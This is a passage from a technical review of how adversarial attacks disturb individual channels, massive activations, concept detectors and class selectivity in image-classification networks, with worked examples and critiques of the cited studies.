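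| Model used to design the images | Correlation with recorded responses, first monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

Each figure averages only five sites, but the gap is large and appeared in both animals. In a conference abstract for *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Binxu Wang (2025) describes a broader version of the experiment with five macaques and ten networks. Adversarially trained networks of two different architectures gave the most reliable control, so the advantage isn't limited to ResNets. Neither experiment restricted the image changes to a small size. The results show that robust models can identify directions of image change that the neurons respond to, but not how much a tiny perturbation would alter those responses.

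A model can predict neurons' responses well and still fail to control them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain this by features that hardly vary in natural images. Suppose features A and B have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 over natural images, and a neuron responds only to A. A fitted model correctly gives A a weight of 1 but wrongly gives B a weight of 5. Because B varies so little, the model's predictions on natural images still correlate with the true responses at 0.999.

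An attack designed on this model moves mostly along B. The model predicts that a step of length 1 along its weights will raise the response by 5.1, but the real neuron's response rises by only 0.2. A step of the same length along A alone would raise it by 1, and the flawed model would predict this correctly. This fits their observation that some models that can't design effective images can still recognise the ones that better models design.

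The features that vary little in real images are mostly fine-grained patterns, and Wang and colleagues report that models that fail at control tend to produce such patterns. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on anything that a tiny change can create, which may be why robust models waste less of the perturbation.

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023), in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, got working models another way. They trained models directly on V4 responses to about 78,000 images, then shrank them to roughly 150 filters per neuron. Photographs slightly altered using these small models raised or lowered the responses of real V4 neurons as predicted. The average change to a pixel was 4% of its range, more than the 3.1% that an epsilon of 8/255 allows for any pixel, so the result doesn't show that the models would succeed at the limits Guo and colleagues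 used.

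## Altering chosen channels to test cause and effect

An attack can greatly change a channel's activation without that change causing the error, so the correlation that Zhang and colleagues found between sensitivity and importance doesn't establish cause. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021), an attack that pushed a handwritten 0 towards a 9 strongly changed several units that seemed to have no effect on the prediction. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that PGD attacks that failed to change the prediction still lowered the activations of all neurons.

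Earlier experiments scaled down or pruned sensitive channels. This tests whether the network relies on those channels, not whether their shifts cause the error. A more direct method is to swap a channel's output between the clean and adversarial images and see whether the predicted class changes.

### Restoring a channel and inserting its shift

A researcher can run the network on the adversarial image with one channel restored to its clean output, or on the clean image with one channel's adversarial output inserted. In the four-channel example, the margin is 3.9 on the clean image and −0.1 on the adversarial one. Swapping one channel at a time gives these margins.

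| Channel | Neuron sensitivity | Adversarial image, channel restored | Clean image, shift inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 3.9 |

Restoring either channel 1 or channel 3 corrects the answer, but inserting either channel's shift alone doesn't cause the error. Each shift is therefore necessary for this error but not sufficient on its own. Restoring channel 2, which has the highest neuron sensitivity, doesn't change the answer.

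*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reported a similar result in a real network under a different disturbance, a grainy kind of image noise called speckle. It identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, but restoring only those neurons didn't improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that restoring and inserting (which they call "denoising" and "noising") are not symmetric. In the example, the answer stays right as long as channel 1 or channel 3 is clean, so restoring finds both channels and inserting finds neither. A stronger attack that lowered channel 1 from 4 to 0 and raised channel 3 from 0.1 to 0.8 would reverse this. Inserting channel 1's shift alone would give a margin of −0.1, and inserting channel 3's alone would give −0.3, so either shift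 is enough to make the answer wrong. Restoring only one channel would leave the answer wrong because the other would still be shifted, so someone who restored one channel at a time would conclude that no channel mattered.

Restoring is also a lenient test when an attack only just succeeds. In the original example, the true class loses by 0.1, so restoring any channel that reduced the margin by more than 0.1 would correct the answer. Inserting is strict here because a single shift has to remove nearly the whole margin.

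Both tests can put a network into a state that no image would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a class whose activations fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. The paper also shows that such states can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. This matters little in the penultimate layer, where only a weighted sum remains to be computed. In an early layer, the rest of the network has to process the mixture, so an error might come from the mismatch between channels rather than from the attack.

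### Swapping channels in the first layer

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, used insertion on real networks and called the method Adversarial Intervention. They chose the first convolutional layer because they expected small disturbances there to grow as they pass through the network. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), retraining only the late layers on adversarial images failed to make a network robust, which is further evidence that early layers matter.

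For each image, they computed the first layer's output $h$ on the clean version and $h'$ on the adversarial version. They then chose a set of channels $\Phi$ and built a mixture,

$$h^{\Phi} = h \cdot m^{\Phi} + h' \cdot (1 - m^{\Phi}) ,$$

where the mask $m^{\Phi}$ is 0 for the channels in $\Phi$ and 1 for the rest. The remaining layers processed the mixture as usual. All the test images were ones that the network classified correctly when clean, so any error came from the inserted channels.

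The main attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The maximum perturbation (epsilon) was 8/255 for the colour images and 0.30 of the pixel range for the digits. When every channel was adversarial, the attack reduced accuracy to zero on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Network | Channels in first layer | Clean accuracy | Damage from the worst combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
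| MNIST-37 (only the digits 3 and 7) | Four-layer CNN | 16 | 98.92% | Over 70% of images with 7 channels |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 92.27% | Up to 98% of images with 3 channels |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 96.07% | Over 50% of images with 4 channels |

Coppola and Lee tested combinations of channels instead of choosing channels by a sensitivity score. They tried all 65,535 combinations in each of the two 16-channel networks, but only combinations of up to four channels for Imagenette, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. They scored each combination by how much it reduced accuracy and by the average distance it moved the class scores. They scored a single channel by averaging the scores of all combinations of a given size that included it.

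On CIFAR-10, the most damaging single channel caused errors on up to 19% of images, so three channels acting separately could account for errors on at most 57%. The worst set of three caused errors on up to 98%. This means that on at least 41% of images, three shifts together caused an error that none of them would have caused alone, much as channels 1 and 3 do in the example. Most of the 560 possible sets of three did little harm, which suggests that combining clean and adversarial channels isn't very damaging in itself.

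The experiment also contains a restoring test, although the paper doesn't present it as one. Inserting 15 of the 16 adversarial channels is the same as starting from the adversarial image and restoring the remaining channel to its clean values. Reporting those results by restored channel would show which first-layer shifts are necessary for errors as well as which are sufficient.

### The same channels under other attacks

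Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other attacks. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest overall change to an image that causes an error. HopSkipJump also searches for a small change, but uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients. With all channels adversarial, accuracy was 0.37% under the Carlini and Wagner attack and 1.86% under HopSkipJump.

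Under these attacks, accuracy fell sharply only when nearly all the channels were adversarial. The paper suggests that the attacks spread the disturbance over more channels. A simpler explanation may be that both attacks stop close to the point where the classifier's answer changes. Auto-PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer is wrong, so a few of its shifts may be enough to cause an error. An attack that only just succeeds needs almost all of its shifts, so the image is classified correctly if a few channels are left clean.

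Even so, the combinations that moved the class scores most were largely the same for all three attacks. This is the study's best evidence that certain channels are weak points whatever the attack. But it only concerns how far the scores moved, and scores can move far without changing the classifier's answer. With the example's full set of weights, inserting channel 3's shift moves the two class scores by a distance of 3.54, and inserting channel 4's moves them almost as far, by 3.39, although channel 4 has no effect on the answer.

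The agreement between attacks could also mean that some channels strongly influence the class scores however they are disturbed. Inserting channel activations from images with random noise would help test this. If the noise gave the same ranking, the ranking would be little evidence of a weakness that attacks in particular exploit.

Coppola and Lee never compare the size of a channel's shift with the effect of inserting it, so their study doesn't show whether large shifts predict large damage. Their closest result is that channels whose filters had larger weights (measured by the square root of the sum of their squares) tended to rank as more damaging. They reason that larger weights amplify the noise in the image.

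I would be cautious about that explanation. The correlation includes each channel once for every combination size, so the 240 points for a 16-channel layer come from only 16 filters. A filter's magnitude is also partly arbitrary, because ResNet-20 normally has batch normalisation after its first convolution, which cancels any rescaling of the filter. Swapping a channel's clean and adversarial outputs avoids this scale problem.

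None of the three networks was adversarially trained, so the study can't show whether adversarial training removes the damaging combinations, spreads the damage over more channels or merely makes each shift smaller. Running the same swaps on an adversarially trained ResNet-20 would be a natural next step.

### Very large activations and late robustness

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue, roughly, that a network would be less safe without its largest activations, even if large filters and large outputs go with damage. Massive activations are a few values, typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than a network's other hidden activations. Researchers first described them in language models. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers, with values of about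 15,000 in a ResNet-18 and 2,000 in a vision transformer.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. It also has a class token, which gathers information from the patches and provides the final prediction. In the transformers studied, the massive activations appeared in the class token, starting in early layers. In the ResNet-18, they were in particular channels and grew gradually from layer to layer.

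In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the largest activations occurred in the same positions for images of the same digit, but the positions differed between digits. The paper shows this for three digits, with seven images each, and does not make the same comparison for the ResNet-18 or the transformers. In language models, by contrast, massive activations usually stay in the same positions whatever the input.

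The argument linking them to robustness concerns the points at which ReLUs switch on or off. For a ReLU with input weights $w$ and constant $b$, the distance from the current activations $x$ to the switching point is

$$\frac{\left|w^{\top}x + b\right|}{\lVert w\rVert} .$$

A ReLU with weights (1, 1), a constant of 0 and input activations (1, −0.9) is 0.07 from its switching point, so a tiny change can switch it off. If the first activation grows to 100, the distance rises to 70. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently dominant activation keeps the network away from all its switching points, provided that activation has enough weight in every ReLU. The proof covers fully connected layers with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), but not attention or normalisation, which transformers use.

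A network far from its switching points behaves linearly near an image, but that doesn't make it robust. Even a purely linear classifier, which has no switching points, can change its answer when small changes to thousands of pixels add up. Coppola and Lee recount an early explanation of adversarial images, which held that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear.

The evidence for a link with robustness comes from very long training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under PGD began to rise after about 10,000 steps, long after it had learned the task, and by 200,000 steps nearly matched its accuracy on clean images. Over the same period, the switching points moved away from the training images and towards the boundaries between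 classes. Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations grew at about the same time.

*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) casts serious doubt on this late robustness. The study reproduced the rise under PGD, then attacked the same kind of ResNet-18 with stronger methods. Almost no robust accuracy remained at an epsilon of 0.06 (about 15/255).

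They trace the false result partly to rounding. A network trained for a very long time with the usual loss produces ever larger class scores. Once the true class's score exceeds every other by more than about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other classes' terms in the loss to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Rescaling the scores so that no two differ by more than 20 made the attack work again. In smaller networks trained with a different loss, the false result arose because the optimiser's steps were too large, which made training unstable and left many neurons permanently inactive.

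Fahradyan and colleagues tried to rule out such failures by using AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. But their perturbation limit for the ResNet-18 and the transformers was 0.0025, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale and only 8% of the usual 8/255. They also ran the gradient-based attacks for only ten steps. The two sets of results are compatible, since a network can withstand a tiny change and fail completely under one 24 times as large. I think some late robustness at the tiny limit is plausible, but adversarial training provides much stronger robustness.

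Large activations and apparent robustness may also have a common cause. Without normalisation, a ResNet's outputs can grow very large during long training, and large class scores disable PGD. The study tracks the sum of the three largest activations, which would rise even if every channel grew by the same factor. Measuring the largest activations relative to the typical one would show whether a few channels had come to dominate.

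### Setting the largest activations to zero

An intervention gives better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation does. Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 to zero, and compared the effect with that of zeroing four random activations. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

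| Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency under attack | Nearby switching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Four largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Four random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |

Zeroing the largest activations nearly halved consistency and brought the switching points closer, as the theory predicts. The percentages in the first two rows are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128 images. The fall in consistency would then amount to 23 images, which is probably too many to be chance. The paper gives no such figures for the ResNet-18, so it lacks causal evidence for convolutional channels.

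The random activations are a weak control because they are tiny by comparison, so setting them to zero hardly changes anything. Zeroing a value in the thousands is a drastic change, and it also lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points. A damaged network might well change its predictions more easily for reasons unrelated to what those activations originally did. Earlier work on language models found that replacing massive activations with their average values did almost no harm, while zeroing them did a lot. Trying both replacements in the image classifiers would show whether stability depends on the activations being large or on their varying with the image.

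### Is a high activation a bad sign?

The massive-activations study concerns how active a channel is on clean images, while Bai and colleagues' finding that attacks raise activations in standard networks concerns how much that activity changes under attack. A channel that is very active on every clean image can hardly change under attack, and a nearly inactive one can cause an error by switching on. So although the two results seem to conflict, the massive-activations study doesn't refute the view that an abnormal rise is a warning sign.

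The direction of change isn't a reliable sign either. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) compares the largest activation in each layer of three large vision transformers before and after an attack. It fell sharply in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP but rose slightly in DeiT-III, mainly in the last few layers. The comparison uses only one image per network, so the pattern may not be typical, but it shows that a successful attack doesn't always raise the largest activations.

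Pulfer and colleagues infer that attacks exploit massive activations. They trained extra tokens that made the networks much more stable, and in DINOv2 these tokens also returned the largest activations to their usual values. In OpenCLIP, the activations seemed to increase further, yet the network still became more stable. Because the tokens affect the whole network, neither result isolates the effect of the massive activations. Restoring only those activations on attacked images would test whether changes in them cause the errors, and inserting their attacked values into clean images would test whether those changes alone are enough to cause errors.

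## Concepts and class selectivity in the units that attacks disturb

Swapping a channel's clean and adversarial outputs can test whether the change in its output causes an error, but not what the channel normally responds to. If attacks mainly disturbed channels that respond to animal fur, for example, that would help explain why cat images are so easily misclassified under attack. To look for such patterns, some researchers give each channel a label, such as "dog" or "striped", and others measure how much more strongly it responds to one class than to others.

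### Labelling a channel by what it responds to

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare the regions where a channel is active with regions that people have marked. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each channel $k$, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and keep the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region marked with concept $c$, the match between channel and concept is their intersection over union:

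$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x \left|M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)\right|}{\sum_x \left|M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)\right|} .$$

Suppose the active region and the marked region each cover 100 pixels and share 8 of them. Their union is 192 pixels, so the score is 8/192, or 0.042. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector of a concept if its score is above 0.04, so this channel qualifies. The cutoff is stricter than it looks for common concepts, because the active region is so small. A colour that covers 12.5% of all pixels can't score above 0.04 even if every active pixel has that colour.

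Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels for AlexNet's human-interpretable channels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. Bau and colleagues also replaced the fifth layer's 256 channels with random mixtures that kept all the layer's information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so single channels match human concepts far better than random mixtures do.

A channel's concept label doesn't establish what the channel contributes to the classifier's prediction, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues. The paper adds that only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 cutoff, even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors.

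### Suppressing the true class, promoting another

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, first asked what each part of a perturbation does to the class scores. They attacked ImageNet photographs so that a ResNet-101 or an Inception-v3 would choose a particular wrong class, using four attacks, and divided each perturbation into a grid of small squares. They then removed the perturbation from one square at a time. If this raises the true class's score by $d_0$ and lowers the target class's score by $d_t$, the square's promotion-suppression ratio is

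$$r = \log_2\left(\frac{d_t}{d_0}\right) .$$

A square with $r$ above 1 promotes the target more than twice as much as it suppresses the true class, and is called promotion-dominated. A square with $r$ below −1 is suppression-dominated, and one with $r$ between −1 and 1 is balanced. For example, if removing a square raises the true class's score by 0.2 and lowers the target's by 0.8, then $r = 2$ and the square is promotion-dominated.

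Suppression-dominated squares tended to lie on the parts of the image that supported the true class, and promotion-dominated squares on the parts that supported the target. In one attack that changed an image's label from "flatworm" to "knot", Xu and colleagues allowed changes only in the region that supported "flatworm". The attack then needed a much larger perturbation, with a maximum of 1.2 instead of 0.25. This is a single image, but the result fits the definition of the margin as the difference between the two classes' scores, since an attacker who can't raise the target's score has to close the margin by lowering the true class's score alone.

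The same division appears in the channels. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* examined five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and ranked channels by their importance to each class. Successful PGD attacks lowered the activations of channels important to the true class and raised those of channels important to the newly predicted class. Other channels changed only slightly. The first two changes are almost certain to appear in some form near the output, for the same reason that Yan and colleagues' result for standard networks was unsurprising. The small change in the other channels is more informative, because an attack could also have disturbed channels that matter to neither class.

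### Are the disturbed channels the interpretable ones?

Xu and colleagues then applied network dissection to a ResNet-152, which they attacked with untargeted PGD on the Broden images. They defined a unit's sensitivity as the average change in its active region:

$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert M_k(x) - M_k(x')\right\rVert_2\right] .$$

Each position of $M_k$ is 1 if the unit's activation is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, so the norm is the square root of the number of positions that switch. Using thresholds avoids the scale problem, because multiplying a channel's output by ten also multiplies its threshold by ten. But changes that don't cross the threshold don't affect the score. If the four channels of the example had thresholds of 5, 1.5, 0.5 and 3, channels 2 and 3 would each score 1.41 and channels 1 and 4 would score zero, although channel 1 accounts for a quarter of the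 lost margin.

A unit's interpretability here is its IoU averaged over all concepts. In most comparisons across four layers, the 10 to 100 most sensitive units in a layer were significantly more interpretable than randomly chosen groups of the same size (p < 0.05). The link between sensitivity and interpretability was stronger in the two deeper layers.

They describe the connection as strong, but a small p-value shows only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. The average is also a strange measure of interpretability, because it is the same for a unit that scores 0.2 for "dog" and zero for everything else as for one that scores 0.01 for each of twenty concepts, though only the first would count as a detector. Xu and colleagues also give the threshold for the active region as the top 5% of activations, ten times the area that Bau and colleagues used, but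 keep the 0.04 cutoff for detectors.

They also counted the detectors of each kind among the 100 most sensitive units in each layer. Colour and texture detectors dominated in the early layers, and object and part detectors became more common in the late ones. Bau and colleagues had found the same progression among all units, so these counts don't show that attacks disturb some kinds of concept more than others. The two illustrated attacks are more suggestive. When an attack turned a table lamp into a sofa, lamp detectors in the last layer responded less and sofa detectors more. When an attack turned an airliner into a seashore, an early detector of blue hardly changed, as one might expect, since sky and sea are both blue.

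In a preliminary test, Xu and colleagues switched off ten sensitive, interpretable units in the last convolutional layer.

| Units switched off | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten random units | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive units | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

Suri and Evans, by contrast, made a network less robust by removing neurons with low delta-values. Those neurons strongly influence the answer, while units with a high $v(k)$ don't necessarily, so removing the high-$v(k)$ units may harm the network less. The random control also rules out the possibility that removing any ten units would help. But accuracy was falling steeply between 10 and 100 steps in every row, so a longer attack might eliminate most of the advantage. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the attacker knew which units were masked. If the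 attack ignored the masking, an attacker who took it into account would probably do better.

### Simpler features after adversarial training

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared what units respond to in standard and adversarially trained networks. They trained an AlexNet, a GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 against seven steps of PGD, with an L2 limit of 3, and downloaded standard versions of the same networks. They report three "simplicity biases" in the adversarially trained networks: smoother filters, more detectors of colours and textures, and fewer concepts per unit.

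They measured a filter's smoothness by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights, which is lower for smoother filters. Each cell below gives the value for the standard network first and the adversarially trained one second. The last column covers only photographs that both networks classified correctly before the noise was added.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Total variation | Accuracy with random (Gaussian) noise |
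|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% to 39.8% | 0.2% to 22.3% | 110.2 to 63.6 | 10.8% to 56.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% to 43.6% | 0.1% to 31.2% | 36.5 to 22.8 | 56.4% to 26.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% to 57.9% | 0.4% to 36.1% | 18.4 to 20.0 | 45.7% to 33.6% |

Chen and colleagues argue that smooth filters make a network robust by blocking pixel-level noise. The AlexNet results seem to support this, because noise made the first layer's maps rougher in the standard network but hardly affected them in the adversarially trained one. The results for the other two networks don't fit this explanation. Adversarial training made GoogLeNet's filters much smoother, yet its accuracy on noisy images fell by more than half. ResNet-50 became robust to PGD although its filters were slightly rougher on average (the first layer's were smoother). Total variation, the measure of smoothness, halves if all of a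 filter's weights halve, so part of any difference may reflect the size of the weights.

For the second bias, Chen and colleagues labelled each channel with the concept for which it had the highest IoU. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training was associated with 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. The detected objects also became simpler. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog channels and 13 fewer cat channels, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings.

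The paper doesn't mention a minimum overlap for these labels, so some "colour detectors" may be channels that match no concept well. But a different method gives the same trend. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, labelled the units of two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. They used CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to score how well each concept describes the images that activate a unit, and kept only labels that scored above a threshold. The adversarially trained network had 30 colour units and the standard one had 2. In the last block of layers, the standard network had 15 units for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats, while the adversarially trained one had 1, 3 and 3.

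Khan and colleagues suggest that channels that detect objects depend on fine-grained patterns that small perturbations easily alter, while colours are harder to change. This is plausible for large patches of colour, but neither study measured how far the labelled channels shift under attack. Chen and colleagues also found more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors in a ResNet-50 trained on images with scrambled textures, so the change in labels isn't specific to adversarial training.

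The third bias is smaller. In AlexNet, the average channel had an IoU of at least 0.01 with 26.07 concepts in the standard network and 22.43 in the adversarially trained one, or 14% fewer. Chen and colleagues infer that there are strictly fewer inputs with which an attacker can make the network misbehave. That doesn't follow, because the concepts were counted on ordinary photographs, and an adversarial image can activate a channel without containing any of its usual concepts.

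They also tested what the labelled channels do by switching them off one at a time and showing the network images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either cue, about 67% matched the shape for the adversarially trained networks, compared with 25% for the standard ones. Yet the "texture" channels of the adversarially trained AlexNet mattered about as much for recognising shapes as for recognising textures. For example, a channel labelled "banded" helped it recognise knives and bottles by both shape and texture. So having more texture detectors doesn't mean that a network relies more on texture.

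### The class selectivity index

Class selectivity doesn't require concept labels. It compares a unit's average pooled activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

A channel that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the channel responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Multiplying the channel's output by ten doesn't change the index.

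A low index doesn't mean that a channel is uninformative. Suppose a channel averages 2 on five animal classes and 0 on five vehicle classes. It separates the two groups perfectly, but $\mu_{-\max}$ is 8/9, so its index is only 0.38. The index is also silent about which class the channel prefers. If an attack made a cat channel respond only to dogs, the index would be 1 before and after. (Attacks on single sites in monkey cortex could overturn a preference in much this way.)

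### Training networks to be more or less selective

Most earlier work on selectivity either measured correlations or removed selective units from a trained network. Neither method can easily isolate the effect of selectivity. Selective units may differ from others in depth, output size or final weights, and any of these differences could explain a correlation. Removing a unit tests only whether a network that learned to use it still works without it, and can miss an important property if several units share it.

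Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead made selectivity part of the training objective. They averaged the index over the units of each layer and then over layers, and subtracted $\alpha$ times this average from the loss. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one discourages it, so the researchers could choose which networks became selective. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points at each setting of $\alpha$.

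In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), average selectivity was 0.35 without the extra term. At $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and clean accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was back to about its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested, to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether penalizing selectivity had just moved it from single channels into combinations of channels. Even the most selective combination they could find became less selective as they strengthened the penalty.

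Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same method to study robustness, first testing ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Lowering selectivity with $\alpha = -2$ raised the ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because the two papers' combined figures show that the network kept about 26% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images without the penalty and at least 32% with it. Lowering selectivity also improved a ResNet-50 on 14 of the 15 types and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 on 14 of 19. Raising selectivity slightly made no difference, and raising it further reduced accuracy.

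The effect reversed under adversarial attack. With very small perturbations, the less selective networks did better because they started from higher clean accuracy. The more selective networks overtook them as the perturbations grew, under both PGD and a single-step attack. The paper shows this only in plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

The PGD attack was also much milder than its stated limit of 16/255 suggests. Each step changed a pixel by 0.0001, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, forty steps can change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255. The single-step attack used larger perturbations, but it is a weak attack. To check for misleading gradients, Leavitt and Morcos attacked ordinary networks and tested the resulting images on the others. The more selective networks again did better when the perturbations were large. Misleading gradients are therefore unlikely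 to explain everything, but images made for one network often fail on another that has learned different features.

### More directions for an attack to use

Leavitt and Morcos explain the reversal partly by dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and counted how many of these directions were needed to cover 95% of the total variation. Two channels that always rise and fall together, for instance, need only one direction.

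In the early layers, less selective networks had higher-dimensional activations, and corruptions and attacks also caused higher-dimensional changes in those networks. Attacks raised the dimensionality more than corruptions did. Leavitt and Morcos argue that spreading information over many units weakens the effect of an ordinary corruption but gives an attacker more directions to exploit.

This part of the evidence is correlational, because the experiments controlled selectivity but only measured dimensionality. Part of the contrast between attacks and corruptions could also have a simpler explanation. Fog alters most images in a similar way, whereas PGD computes a separate change for each image, so its effects will tend to point in more directions.

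The more selective networks also had smaller gradients of the class scores with respect to the image, which Leavitt and Morcos interpret as greater stability. But the size of these gradients depends partly on the scale of the final weights, so it would be better to compare the gradients relative to the margin.

### Does adversarial training make units selective?

Leavitt and Morcos report that, excluding units that never activate, PGD training raises average selectivity, and raises it more with more attack steps. Khan and colleagues' counts seem to show the opposite, since their adversarially trained network had far fewer units for dogs, cars and cats.

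The two results may be compatible. The index averages over all layers, while the counts come from one layer. A unit can also be selective for a class without detecting an object. For example, a "blue" channel that responds mostly to aeroplanes has a high index but a colour label. The training differed too. Leavitt and Morcos used the same tiny steps for training as for testing, so their networks may have trained on perturbations far smaller than the 8/255 that Khan and colleagues used.

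Chen and colleagues' networks provide some support for the claim that selectivity trades one kind of robustness for the other. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy on corrupted images from 58.3% to 38.8% in GoogLeNet and from 56.9% to 48.8% in ResNet-50, where accuracy in fog fell from 64.5% to 3.7%. But it raised the average from 35.1% to 44.9% in AlexNet, so the trade-off isn't universal.

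Training networks to differ in selectivity shows that the extra loss term changes robustness, but not that selectivity itself is responsible, because the term also changed clean accuracy, dimensionality and gradient size. A second penalty that changed those properties but not selectivity would help separate their effects. The experiment also compares whole networks, so it doesn't show whether the selective channels within a network are the ones that stay steady under attack.

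## Features spread across several channels

Almost every score so far measures one channel at a time, which works best if each feature has its own channel. But a network can spread a feature over several channels. Suppose fur in an image raises channel 1 by 3 and channel 2 by 4. The feature is then the direction (0.6, 0.8) across the two channels, and its strength is the weighted sum of their outputs, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Other features may also raise or lower both channels, so neither channel represents only fur.

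A network can store more features than it has channels by spreading each feature across several channels, which researchers call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were usually present, but it stored more when each feature was rare.

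The price is interference. If there are more directions than channels, they can't all be at right angles, so the presence of one feature partly registers as another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this as follows. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length one, then reading off feature $j$ from the layer's activations $h$ gives

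$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \left(v_j^{\top} v_i\right) .$$

Interference is the sum of what other features contribute to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It is usually small because few features are present at once, but an attacker can produce combinations that never occur in ordinary images. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker can raise every feature by 0.2. Raising the feature directly adds 0.2 to its reading, and raising the other 50 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the attacker is instead limited in the overall (L2) size of the change to the features, interference increases the largest possible shift by only 22%.

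### Turning the axes

If features are directions, the channels are just one possible set of axes for describing a layer, and the scores depend on which set one uses. Take the pooled activations $F$ and the weight differences $w$ that produce the margin, and rotate both by the same rotation $R$:

$$(Rw)^{\top}(RF) = w^{\top}R^{\top}R\,F = w^{\top}F .$$

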